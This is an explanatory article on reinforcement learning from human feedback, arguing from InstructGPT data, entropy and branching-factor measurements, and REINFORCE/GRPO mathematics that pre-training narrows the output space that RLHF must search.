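# How pre-training narrows the output space that reinforcement learning from human feedback must search

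## How human feedback trains a language model, and how many outputs it could search

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare responses to the same prompt, a separate model learns to predict which response they will prefer, and the language model then learns to write responses that the separate model scores highly. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games. It later became a standard stage in turning text predictors into assistants such as ChatGPT. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces the method's roots further back, to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

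A language model could in principle write an astronomical number of responses to any prompt. Yet reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) improves the model with comparatively little training and only one score for each finished response. The usual explanation is that pre-training, the earlier training on ordinary text, has already concentrated probability on a small set of sensible outputs, so RLHF has far fewer outputs to search.

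### From next-token prediction to InstructGPT

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate a response, a program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. Reinforcement learning researchers call the model a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token or whole response.

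Pre-training sets these probabilities by prediction, over trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. For a text $x_1,\dots,x_T$ and a model $\pi_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, it minimises

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\log \pi_\theta(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t).$$

The sum is small when the model gave high probability to the tokens that came next. Probabilities over the vocabulary must add up to one, so raising the probability of tokens that people wrote lowers the total probability of tokens they didn't write. Any narrowing of the output space starts with this shift in probability.

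The result is a base model, which continues text well but follows instructions badly. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, call this problem "objective mismatch", because capturing the statistics of text is a different goal from doing what a user wants. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the three steps they used to address the mismatch in OpenAI's InstructGPT, which became the template for most later work. They began with GPT-3 at three sizes, from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters, and hired about 40 contractors.

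The contractors first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers. This step, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), keeps the next-token objective of pre-training and changes only the training text.

Next came the reward model, which takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a number $r(x,y)$. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses, and each ranking supplied between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model learned from them through the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a difference in scores into a probability of preference:

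$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

When two outputs have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring output's chance to 73%. The signal was noisy, as contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training data with about 70% accuracy.

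In the last step, the SFT model wrote responses to about 31,000 further prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored the responses, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the language model to score higher. PPO is a policy-gradient method, which means it samples responses and raises or lowers their probability according to their reward. It adds a learned estimate of the reward a partial response is likely to earn and a limit on the size of each update.

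Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the largest GPT-3. Both comparisons measure the effect of the whole training pipeline, including the demonstrations. InstructGPT's 73% win rate against the SFT model is a better measure of what reinforcement learning contributed. It still doesn't isolate that contribution cleanly, because the SFT baseline was trained on 16 passes over the demonstrations, while the model that entered reinforcement learning was trained on two.

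Developers have since extended the same training methods to verifiable rewards, where an automatic check, such as whether a final answer is correct, replaces the reward model. Lambert notes that the policy-gradient algorithms work with either kind of score. However, a check on an arithmetic answer is nearly always right and usually returns pass or fail, while a reward model returns a graded, fallible estimate of what people prefer, so findings about one may not hold for the other.

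### Text generation as a decision process

Reinforcement learning requires a task to be defined by states, actions and rewards. Chaudhari and colleagues describe text generation as a Markov decision process, the standard formal model of step-by-step choice. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. Appending that token produces the next state, and the reward comes from the reward model.

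This process is unusual in two ways. First, its transitions are deterministic. A model that writes "the" always ends up with the old text plus "the", whereas a robot that steps forward may slip. Once the prompt is fixed, all the randomness in a response comes from the model's sampling. Second, the reward comes only at the end of the sequence. Annotators judge complete answers, so the reward model learns to score those, and individual tokens receive no reward. When a 100-token response scores badly, the score doesn't show which token was responsible. Chaudhari and colleagues expect this delay to increase the number of samples that training needs, and add that a large vocabulary, 32,000 tokens in Meta's LLaMA models, "blows up the search space".

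Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to Basics* that the same task can be described more simply. If transitions are deterministic and only the finished text earns a reward, the intermediate states can be dropped, leaving a prompt, one action consisting of the entire response, and a score. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine, where each pull of the lever is a separate game with its own payout. Ouyang and colleagues also describe their training environment as a bandit, although their PPO algorithm worked token by token inside it.

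The token-level and whole-response views give the same probabilities, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The size of the search is also the same, since a hundred successive choices among 32,000 tokens allow 32,000<sup>100</sup> possible responses. The views differ in how they assign credit. In the token-level view, PPO uses its value estimate to assign credit to each token separately, while in the whole-response view every token in a response receives the same credit.

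### The REINFORCE update and the KL penalty

REINFORCE is the simplest policy-gradient method. The model samples a response and receives a score. The algorithm works out which small change to the parameters would make that exact response more likely, then applies the change in proportion to how far the score lies above some baseline, or its reverse if the score lies below. Averaged over prompts $x$ from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and over sampled responses $y$, the update direction is

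$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(R(x,y)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big],$$

where $R$ is the reward, $b$ the baseline and $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ the direction in parameter space that makes $y$ more probable. In a small example from Lambert, two responses score 3 and 1. Their average, 2, serves as the baseline, so every token of the better response gets a weight of +1 and every token of the worse one a weight of −1. A clumsy phrase in the better response therefore gains probability along with the rest, and only many samples can average such accidents out. A baseline that does not depend on the sampled response leaves the average update unchanged and reduces its noise.

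The expectation is taken over responses that the model produces, so training must find good responses by sampling them. Supervised fine-tuning can raise the probability of an answer that the model would never have written, because a person supplies the answer, whereas REINFORCE can only reweight the responses it samples (though learning from one response may also affect similar ones). When every sample earns the same score, subtracting a baseline equal to that score makes the update zero.

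RLHF does not usually maximise the reward model's score alone. Its standard objective subtracts a cost for moving away from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the SFT model:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[r(x,y)-\beta\,\Delta(x,y)\big],\qquad \Delta(x,y)=\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

The responses $y$ again come from the model being trained. The average of $\Delta$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution differs from another, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises it. REINFORCE can optimise the whole bracket directly by treating it as the reward $R$. The objective also has an exact theoretical optimum, which is a reweighted copy of the reference model.

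InstructGPT used $\beta=0.02$, so making a response a million times more likely than it was under the SFT model incurred a KL penalty of 0.02 × ln(1,000,000), or about 0.28 reward points. On the Bradley-Terry scale, that much reward corresponds to a 57% to 43% preference. The penalty was therefore small for any single response, and it mainly constrains text that has almost no probability under the SFT model. It still matters, because without a penalty, according to Ahmadian and colleagues, optimising the reward model makes the text less coherent. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed ordinary pre-training updates into the reinforcement learning, after PPO alone had lowered their model's results on several public benchmarks. Lambert reports that many projects that train with verifiable rewards switch the KL penalty off.

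### The size of the raw search

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>450</sup>, possible responses of exactly 100 tokens, compared with roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe. InstructGPT's responses could be up to 1,000 tokens long, and the same vocabulary would allow about 10<sup>4,505</sup> responses of that length.

If a policy picked every token uniformly at random, and one particular 20-token answer earned a reward while everything else earned zero, the policy would produce that answer about once in 10<sup>90</sup> attempts. Until then, REINFORCE's gradient estimates would all be zero, and the parameters would not change.

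Real tasks are easier than this because most questions have many acceptable answers, each with many wordings. But even if 10<sup>30</sup> different 20-token strings were acceptable, random sampling would still need about 10<sup>60</sup> attempts to find one. Graded scores might help more, since small differences in score between strings of noise could guide training toward better outputs. That would require the reward model to rank noise sensibly. It learned from comparisons between readable responses, and Chaudhari and colleagues stress that reward models often score unfamiliar text wrongly, so its scores for noise would probably not be a useful guide.

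Human feedback contains far too little information to narrow the output space enough by itself. Nine responses, with ties allowed, can be ranked in about seven million ways, so one ranking conveys at most 23 bits of information. Singling out one 100-token response from all the possible ones takes about 1,500 bits. The rankings for all 33,000 of InstructGPT's comparison prompts therefore amount to less than 100 kilobytes. The two training stages after pre-training also used less than 2% as much computation as pre-training. For the largest model, Ouyang and colleagues report 4.9 petaflop/s-days for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning, compared with 3,640 for pre-training GPT-3 (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work at 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second).

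Human feedback must be steering something the model already has, because there is too little of it to specify good responses from scratch. That conclusion follows almost from arithmetic alone. What the model already has and how feedback steers it are much less settled, and Chaudhari and colleagues wrote in 2024 that an understanding of why RLHF succeeds "remains largely elusive".

### Concentration, coverage and successful training

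The argument that pre-training makes the search manageable usually combines three claims that can be true or false separately. The first, concentration, is that the starting model gives nearly all its probability to a tiny fraction of the possible outputs. The second, coverage, is that good responses hold a fair share of that probability, so a modest number of samples will contain one. The third is that policy-gradient updates will therefore improve the model. In InstructGPT, reinforcement learning started from the SFT model, which had been fine-tuned on human demonstrations, so even if all three claims hold, this is partly due to the demonstrations and not to pre-training alone.

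A model can concentrate its probability on a few outputs without covering any good answers. A model that gave the same stock phrase in response to every prompt would be an extreme case. Ouyang and colleagues print a milder one. Asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, the largest GPT-3 wrote a list of other story assignments. The list is plausible as web text, where one writing exercise often follows another, but it is not a story. This single sample doesn't show how rarely the model would have written a real one. On another prompt, which asked what a list in a piece of code was for, the printed GPT-3 sample was a set of multiple-choice options instead of an answer. However, the model answered that question in about half of its attempts, so its coverage there was ample. Ouyang and colleagues chose these prompts to illustrate particular behaviours,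 so the two examples are weak evidence of how common either situation is.

A model can also have high coverage, meaning that it gives good responses a large share of the probability, without concentrating its probability on a few responses. If a reward required only that the first token come from one half of the vocabulary, a uniform policy would earn it half the time. Concentration alone can still leave a large search. A model that chose between two equally likely tokens at each step would have 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, possible responses of 100 tokens. No training run could try them all, but it wouldn't need to if good responses were common among them. If good responses hold 1% of the probability, the first one appears after about a hundred samples on average, whether there are a thousand likely responses or 10<sup>30</sup>. The length of the search therefore depends on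 coverage, and concentration shortens it only by taking probability away from bad responses.

Even good coverage does not guarantee that training works. The reward model may score the wrong responses highly, or the updates may be too noisy to improve the model. Ahmadian and colleagues address the problem of noise. They argue that a pre-trained model, given a prompt, puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, and that this concentration makes destructively large and erratic updates unlikely and PPO's safeguards mostly unnecessary. In their experiments, with reward models trained on human preferences, simpler REINFORCE-style methods beat PPO, which supports their practical advice to drop those safeguards. But their argument is about the stability of learning, while the popular explanation is about finding good answers. A model whose few likely responses are all equally poor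 would also produce small, steady updates, but it would learn nothing from them.

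## Measurements: how few outputs a trained model makes likely

### Entropy and the effective number of choices

Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. If a model gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$, the entropy of its next-token distribution is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i,$$

and with the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. A model that is certain of the next token has an entropy of zero. A model that gives 32,000 tokens equal probability has an entropy of ln 32,000, or about 10.4 nats. Raising $e$ to the entropy converts it back into a number of choices, in this case 32,000. For an uneven distribution, $e^H$ is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the same uncertainty. A 90–10 split between two tokens has an entropy of 0.33 nats, or 1.4 effective choices.

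Pre-training loss, like entropy, is measured in nats per token. A model with an average loss of $L$ nats per token predicts human text about as well as a uniform guess among $e^L$ tokens that include the right one, so a loss of 2 nats corresponds to about 7 effective choices. But loss depends on what people wrote, while entropy depends only on the model's probabilities, so a model that confidently predicted the wrong words would have low entropy and a high loss.

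A well-trained model's average entropy nearly equals its average loss on the training data. Zucchet and Linderman (2026) explain why in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*. A language model computes a raw score for each token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Multiplying every logit by a number slightly above 1 sharpens the distribution, and multiplying by a number slightly below 1 flattens it. Once training has converged, neither change can lower the loss, so the average entropy must equal the average loss. Developers usually stop pre-training before full convergence, but Zucchet and Linderman still found close agreement in OLMo 2 and Pythia, two families of openly released models. A base model's loss is therefore a fair guide to its effective number of choices when it continues ordinary text. Larger models have lower losses, so they have fewer effective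 choices.

Base models spread probability too broadly on average. At convergence, a model's average entropy exceeds that of the text it learned from by the KL divergence between the two, so imperfect training leaves some probability on continuations that people would not write.

### Concentration during pre-training

Much of the narrowing happens very early in pre-training. Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri (2026), in *The Geometry of Language Model Logits*, sorted the logits at each prediction from highest to lowest and found that they fall in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of their rank $r$:

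$$z_{(r)}\approx\mu-\alpha\ln r,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p_{(r)}\propto r^{-\alpha}.$$

A steeper slope $\alpha$ means the top few tokens hold more of the probability. In Pythia models, the slope was about 0.2 before training. Most of the change in the curve's shape came early, and the final pattern was clearly visible by step 512 of 143,000. Fully trained models from four families had slopes between about 1.4 and 1.7.

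If this law held across a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the top token would have about 0.01% of the probability at a slope of 0.2 and about 44% at a slope of 1.6. These percentages are rough, because Narashiman and colleagues fitted the line only to the top 2,000 tokens, on passages from ten books. But they indicate how much next-token prediction concentrates probability before any training on demonstrations or human feedback.

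Later pre-training seems to narrow the options for harder tokens too. *HE-SNR* (2026) tracks models through mid-training, a late phase on selected data, and reports that the entropies of harder tokens increasingly clustered around ln 3, equivalent to three equally likely options. The calculation used only the ten most likely tokens, so it omits any probability assigned to the rest.

### Ahmadian and colleagues' measurements of a fine-tuned Llama

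In 2024, Ahmadian and colleagues measured how concentrated a model's next-token probabilities are, to support their case against PPO's safeguards. They fine-tuned a Llama model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens on the preferred responses in a dataset of assistant dialogues, then recorded how much probability the top tokens held at each step of a response. After the first token, the most likely token held about 60% of the probability and the top 16 held more than 90%. The top 32 or 64 held little more. Entropy fell most sharply after the first token and stayed low, rising slightly toward the end.

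Ahmadian and colleagues measured the model that enters reinforcement learning, which is the right model for their argument about training stability. The measurement is much weaker evidence about pre-training, because the model had already been fine-tuned on example responses (SFT) and was answering prompts of the same kind. They accordingly credit "the pre-training and SFT stages" together.

The figures also allow a wide range for the effective number of choices. If the remaining probability were spread as evenly as possible, with 30% shared among the next 15 tokens and 10% among all the others, the entropy would be 2.7 nats, or nearly 16 effective choices. Almost half of that entropy would come from the last 10%. Most responses also include tokens from outside the top 16. At exactly 90% per step, a 100-token response would contain about ten such tokens.

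### The branching factor

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, summarise the spread of whole responses in one number. They picture generation as a tree in which each token choice selects a branch. For responses $Y$ of length $N$ to a prompt $x$, the tree has an effective size of $e^{H(Y\mid x)}$, where $H(Y\mid x)$ is the entropy of the complete response. The branching factor is the width that a perfectly regular tree of the same size and depth would have at every step:

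$$B=\exp\!\left(\frac{H(Y\mid x)}{N}\right).$$

Nobody can compute $H(Y\mid x)$ directly, since it is a sum over every possible response. Yang and colleagues estimate it from 50 sampled responses per prompt. For short responses, they average the entropy of the next-token distribution over all steps. For long ones, they average $-\ln p$ over the sampled tokens, which takes less computation. The value of $-\ln p$ at a given step can be above or below the entropy, but the differences have an expected value of zero and are uncorrelated across steps, so their average approaches zero as the response grows. In their tests, the error became small enough for practical use within about 20 tokens. Fifty samples miss some rare, high-entropy responses, and Yang and colleagues advise treating their absolute figures as lower bounds.

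They applied the measure to base and aligned versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3 with 8 to 70 billion parameters. "Aligned" covers all training after pre-training, including supervised fine-tuning. The tasks were exam questions, news articles, short stories, writing that must avoid banned words, and continuing strings of random characters. Base models had branching factors roughly two to five times those of their aligned versions. The gap was widest at the start of a response, where the branching factor could fall from 12 in a base model to 1.2 in an aligned one. Alignment affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did. Part of the gap may come from formatting, because the aligned models received their prompts in an official chat template.

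These figures all describe a truncated distribution. At each step, Yang and colleagues kept only the most likely tokens needed to reach 90% of the probability, then rescaled their probabilities to add up to one. This is a common way of generating text, but it can hide how widely the remaining probability is spread. If one token has 92% of the probability and a thousand others share the remaining 8% equally, the full distribution has 2.3 effective choices, while the truncated one has 1. Standard policy-gradient training samples from the full distribution, so it searches a wider tree than these branching factors describe.

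Truncation probably doesn't create the difference between base and aligned models, though. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) reports a test in which models picked a number from a range. Instruction tuning lowered the entropy of the answers in every pair of models, and the answers were already concentrated before any truncation. Truncating the distribution at 95% had little effect by comparison.

### Why responses become more predictable as they grow

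The branching factor usually falls as a response proceeds, in base models as well as aligned ones. Yang and colleagues saw the same decline when the prompt was a string of random characters, so the decline does not seem to require a story or an argument that limits what can sensibly come next.

They then tested the cause by replacing the first 30 or 60 tokens of the model's own output with the same number of random tokens and letting generation continue from there. The branching factor jumped at the substitution and then generally declined again in both base and aligned models, though in aligned models it stayed lower throughout and fell faster. One aligned model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, gave an unclear curve, perhaps because its branching factor was already between about 1.1 and 1.4 and estimation noise was large by comparison.

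Yang and colleagues conclude that a model's distribution narrows because the model is continuing its own text, and that alignment changes the level and speed of this narrowing without causing it. The claim about alignment is well supported, since base models show the same pattern. The claim about the model's own text is less certain, because random tokens differ from that text in being nonsense as well as in coming from outside the model. Replacing the model's words with a coherent human passage of the same length would separate these two differences, and might show that any readable text narrows the distribution just as much.

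Most of a response's variety comes from its early tokens. Responses that open differently may differ greatly, but once a model has written 200 tokens, it has few likely ways to continue. So when a training algorithm samples several responses to one prompt, the range of answers it can compare depends heavily on how they open.

### The shares of pre-training, the prompt, fine-tuning and RLHF

Comparing a base model with a finished chat model does not show which stage of training narrowed the distribution. Yang and colleagues also measured a series of publicly released checkpoints on short-story writing. The series includes PPO training against a reward model. The table adds a uniform choice among 32,000 tokens as a starting point and gives each reduction in nats, so that reductions can be added across stages.

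| Stage | Effective choices per token | Reduction (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform choice | 32,000 | – |
| Base model with a prompt | 4.05 | 8.97 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 2.35 | 0.54 |
| After PPO | 2.17 | 0.08 |

By this count, pre-training and the prompt account for about 93% of the narrowing, supervised fine-tuning for about 6%, and PPO for less than 1%. The first share is somewhat too high because truncation removed the tail of the base model's distribution, but the ranking would change only if the base model's full entropy were several times larger. In this pipeline, at least, RLHF only slightly narrows a distribution that is already narrow.

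How much of the narrowing comes from fine-tuning and how much from preference training varies with the recipe. Several comparisons use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Yang and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 by 42.3%, and DPO lowered it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO had the larger effect, at 25.6% compared with 14.9% for fine-tuning. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) also reports a larger effect from DPO in a model based on Mistral-7B, where fine-tuning lowered entropy per token from 1.175 to 1.055 and DPO lowered it further to 0.776.

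Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found evidence that training data affects output diversity more than the training method does. They compared two versions of Olmo 3 trained in the same three stages on different data, and measured how much the meanings of 16 sampled answers varied. One version was trained on reasoning from only two other models, and it lost 62% of the base model's variety in supervised fine-tuning and another 4% in DPO. The other version, fine-tuned on examples from a broader set of sources, lost 38% in fine-tuning and another 23% in DPO. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then raised variety in the first version and lowered it in the second, by only 4 or 5 percentage points. Models that went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning kept 93% on average. None of those runs used a reward model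 trained on human preferences, so the results don't show what RLHF would have done from the same starting point.

It is harder to measure how much of the narrowing comes from the prompt. A prompt narrows what comes next, but more detail does not always narrow it further. Yang and colleagues found that extra headline text lowered the branching factor in news writing, while longer lists of banned words raised it. Some prompts can bring a base model's branching factor very close to an aligned model's. On science and mathematics questions, under standard benchmark settings, the base version of Llama-3-70B had a branching factor of 1.31 and the aligned version 1.28. Those settings included a temperature of 0.6, which sharpens every distribution before sampling, so the prompt was not the only reason for the small gap. A few opening words in the style of an aligned model also lower a base model's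 branching factor. The chat model's narrow distribution is therefore already partly present in the base model, and the right context can bring it out.

### How many texts remain

Small differences in the branching factor compound over a whole response. A model with three effective choices at each of 100 steps has 3<sup>100</sup>, or about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup>, effective responses, while a model with 1.2 choices has about 8 × 10<sup>7</sup>. Even the larger number is only about one in 10<sup>403</sup> of the 10<sup>450</sup> possible texts.

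The absolute numbers are less reliable than the comparison. Raising the branching factor from 1.2 to 1.3 multiplies the number of 100-token responses by about 3,000, and Yang and colleagues' figures are lower bounds on a truncated distribution. The value of 1.2 also comes from the opening of a response in strongly aligned models, so a tree with that branching factor at all 100 steps is only an illustration. Even the 80 million responses in such a tree are far more than RLHF would sample for one prompt.

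Many of these texts are near-duplicates, however. The branching factor counts "The capital is Paris" and "Paris is the capital" separately, though they mean the same thing. Karouzos and colleagues measured how many distinct meanings a set of answers contains. Sixteen answers from the Olmo 3 base model contained about 3.4 distinct meanings on average, and sixteen from the finished models contained about 1.8. The variety of wording held steady or rose. A model may therefore be likely to express quite a small number of different ideas even when the number of likely texts is enormous, although sixteen samples will miss the rare ideas.

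### Why low entropy does not make good answers easy to find

Entropy depends only on the sizes of the probabilities, so swapping the probabilities of the best and worst tokens would leave it unchanged. Low entropy therefore does not show whether a distribution is good. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark results, the base Llama-3-70B and the aligned Llama-3.1-8B had the same branching factor, 1.31, but the 70B model answered 78% of the questions correctly and the 8B model 63%.

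A model can become narrower and worse at the same time. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers repeatedly trained models on text generated by earlier versions, sampling only from the most likely tokens that together held 80% of the probability. Over nine generations, the effective number of next tokens fell from 26.3 to 2.4, while perplexity on human text, which is $e^L$ for a loss of $L$, rose from 50.3 to 2,189. By the end, the models put most of their probability on words that people rarely wrote. Pre-training avoids this because it uses text written by people. Concentrating probability on fewer outputs improves quality only to the extent that the training data suits the task.

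Later training can also concentrate a model's outputs on an arbitrary choice. In the number-picking test in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, no number was better than another, yet instruction tuning made some models pick the same one almost every time. That number differed between models, and the base model's tendencies did not predict it.

The most direct evidence comes from comparing how likely a model is to begin an answer a certain way with how often that opening leads to a correct answer. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, Kim and No (2026) gave an instruction-tuned Qwen model grade-school mathematics problems, forced it to begin with a chosen token and let it finish normally. The most likely first token had an average probability of 65% and led to a correct answer 87.7% of the time. Ordinary sampling would choose the twentieth most likely token only about once in 77,000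 responses, but starting with that token led to a correct answer 85.4% of the time.

The probability of a first token tracked accuracy more closely in a base model than in an instruction-tuned one when Kim and No compared two versions of Gemma4-31B. The base version spread its probability more evenly over first tokens, and its accuracy fell when the answer began with a less likely one. The instruction-tuned version put almost all its probability on one token, but its accuracy barely depended on which token came first. This fits the stage-by-stage measurements. Pre-training removes vast numbers of bad continuations, while some of the later narrowing only picks one acceptable style over another.

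That later narrowing may make the search slightly harder. Kim and No trained models with verifiable rewards, using an algorithm that samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In one version, they spread the samples evenly over several likely first tokens instead of following the model's probabilities. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems from 72.0% to 73.6%. Gains on three small competition sets were larger but came mostly from a handful of problems. This modest improvement came from making the model's choices less concentrated at the first token, the one position where low probability had little to do with being wrong.

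## Mathematical analysis: how one score at the end of a text can guide learning

### Late rewards and rare rewards

Researchers often call the reward in RLHF sparse, which can mean either that it arrives only after the last token or that almost every response earns nothing. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mention Montezuma's Revenge, a notoriously hard Atari game, when explaining why a single final score is difficult to learn from. The comparison fits the first meaning but not the second. A program that plays the game at random almost never scores a point, whereas a reward model gives every response a number, and two different responses seldom get exactly the same one. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, use the bandit description and state that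 on this view the rewards are not sparse.

The reward from a right-or-wrong check can be both late and rare. It comes late for every model because people and programs judge complete texts. How rare it is depends on the starting model. In arithmetic, for example, correct answers are rare only for a model that can hardly do arithmetic.

In most implementations of PPO, every token receives some reward. *DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula, in which each token receives its own share of the KL penalty and the last token also receives the reward model's score. As Chan and colleagues note, the penalty gives no information about how to raise the score.

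### From a final score to individual tokens

A score at the end can still change the probability of the first word. Lambert derives the reason in a few steps. For one prompt $x$, the expected reward is a sum over all possible responses:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y).$$

Training changes only the probabilities, so the gradient is $\sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. Nobody can compute a sum over 10<sup>450</sup> texts. But $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, which turns the sum into an average over responses that the model samples. The logarithm of a response's probability is also the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities. Together these give the REINFORCE update, here without a baseline and written token by token:

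$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[R(x,y)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big].$$

The final score multiplies the gradient of every token's log-probability in the response. The derivation does not use the gradient of the score, so the score can come from a neural network, a unit test or a person.

The same score multiplies every token's update, but the updates differ in size. With the usual conversion of logits into probabilities, a sampled token's logit rises in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the token already had. For each unit of reward, the gradient on the logit is 0.5 for a token with a probability of 50% and 0.01 for a token with 99%, so most of the learning happens where more than one token was reasonably likely.

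This estimate is correct on average but noisy. For example, a model might write 100 tokens, each an even choice between A and B, and receive a reward of 1 if token 37 is A and 0 otherwise. The reward comes only at the end, but half of all responses earn it. With a baseline of ½, every response pushes token 37 towards A, because A always comes with an above-average score and B with a below-average one. The other 99 tokens get pushes of the same size in random directions. Over $n$ responses these partly cancel, leaving combined noise of about $\sqrt{99/n}$ times the signal, so the noise falls to the size of the signal only after about 100 responses.

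Now suppose the model is certain of all but ten of those tokens, and token 37 is one of the ten. Only nine irrelevant choices remain, so about nine responses are enough. This supports Ahmadian and colleagues' argument that a model with concentrated output probabilities gives stable updates. The counts would differ in a real network, where all positions share parameters.

### Baselines, groups and value estimates

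Adding 10 to every score in this example would not change which choice at token 37 is better. Without a baseline, though, training would reinforce every response and rely on the small difference between 10 and 11 to favour the good ones. The variance on each irrelevant token would be about 440 times what it is with a baseline of 10.5, so training would need about 440 times as many responses to average it out.

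Several common algorithms take the baseline from other responses to the same prompt. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each response with the average score of the others in its group. Lambert explains that leaving a response out of its own baseline keeps the gradient estimate exactly unbiased. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning, subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by its standard deviation:

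$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}.$$

Without the division, this differs from RLOO only by a constant factor. Both methods apply this value, called the advantage, to the whole response.

PPO instead credits each token according to how much its value estimate changes at that token. In the 100-token problem, a perfect estimate would stay at ½ until token 37, then jump to 1 or 0 and remain there, so only token 37 would receive credit. But PPO has to learn its estimate from the same end-of-text scores, and may learn it badly. VinePPO instead estimates the value at a point in the response by sampling several continuations and averaging their scores. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, reports that VinePPO improved on PPO on two mathematics benchmarks with an outcome reward, though it had to generate the extra continuations.

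### When right-or-wrong scores produce no update

With a right-or-wrong reward, a group baseline leaves nothing to learn from whenever every response is correct or every response is wrong. If each of $N$ independent responses is correct with probability $p$, the chance of a mixed group is

$$1-(1-p)^N-p^N.$$

| Chance that a response is correct | Mixed groups of 8 | Mixed groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
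| 10<sup>−6</sup> | 1 in 125,000 | 1 in 15,625 |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 47.4% |
| 0.05 | 33.7% | 96.2% |
| 0.5 | 99.2% | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 57.0% | 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 7.7% | 47.4% |

Larger groups help with moderately hard problems, but they do not reduce the average number of responses needed to get the first correct answer. At $p=10^{-6}$, that number is about a million for any group size.

When a correct answer does appear, it has a substantial effect. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the average GRPO update from a group of $N$ answers, $m$ of them correct, as proportional to $\sqrt{m(N-m)}$. In a group of eight, one correct answer produces an update 66% as large as four correct answers do. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the figure would be 44%, so the division gives more relative weight to problems the model rarely solves. These problems contribute little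 to learning mainly because most of their groups contain no correct answers and so produce no update.

In practice, many groups are not mixed. Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Where Groups Split*, trained two Qwen3 models using GRPO with groups of eight and an exact-match reward. On 17,398 mathematics problems, 45.8% of groups were mixed for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 53.4% for the 4-billion-parameter model. On logic puzzles, 37.2% and 42.8% were mixed. Roughly half the computation used to generate answers therefore produced no reward signal. When Ellison and colleagues favoured problems that a short trial run had moved into the mixed range, the smaller model's share of mixed mathematics groups rose to 60.7%, and its average benchmark accuracy rose from 37.7% to 39.5%.

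Average accuracy is a poor guide to how many groups will be mixed. A model that always solved half its problems and never solved the other half would average 50% but produce no mixed groups. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of this pattern in a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school mathematics. In one run with groups of four, 55% of groups were entirely wrong and 14% entirely right, a total of 69%. If every problem had been equally hard, the model's starting accuracy of about 25% would have implied a total of only 32%.

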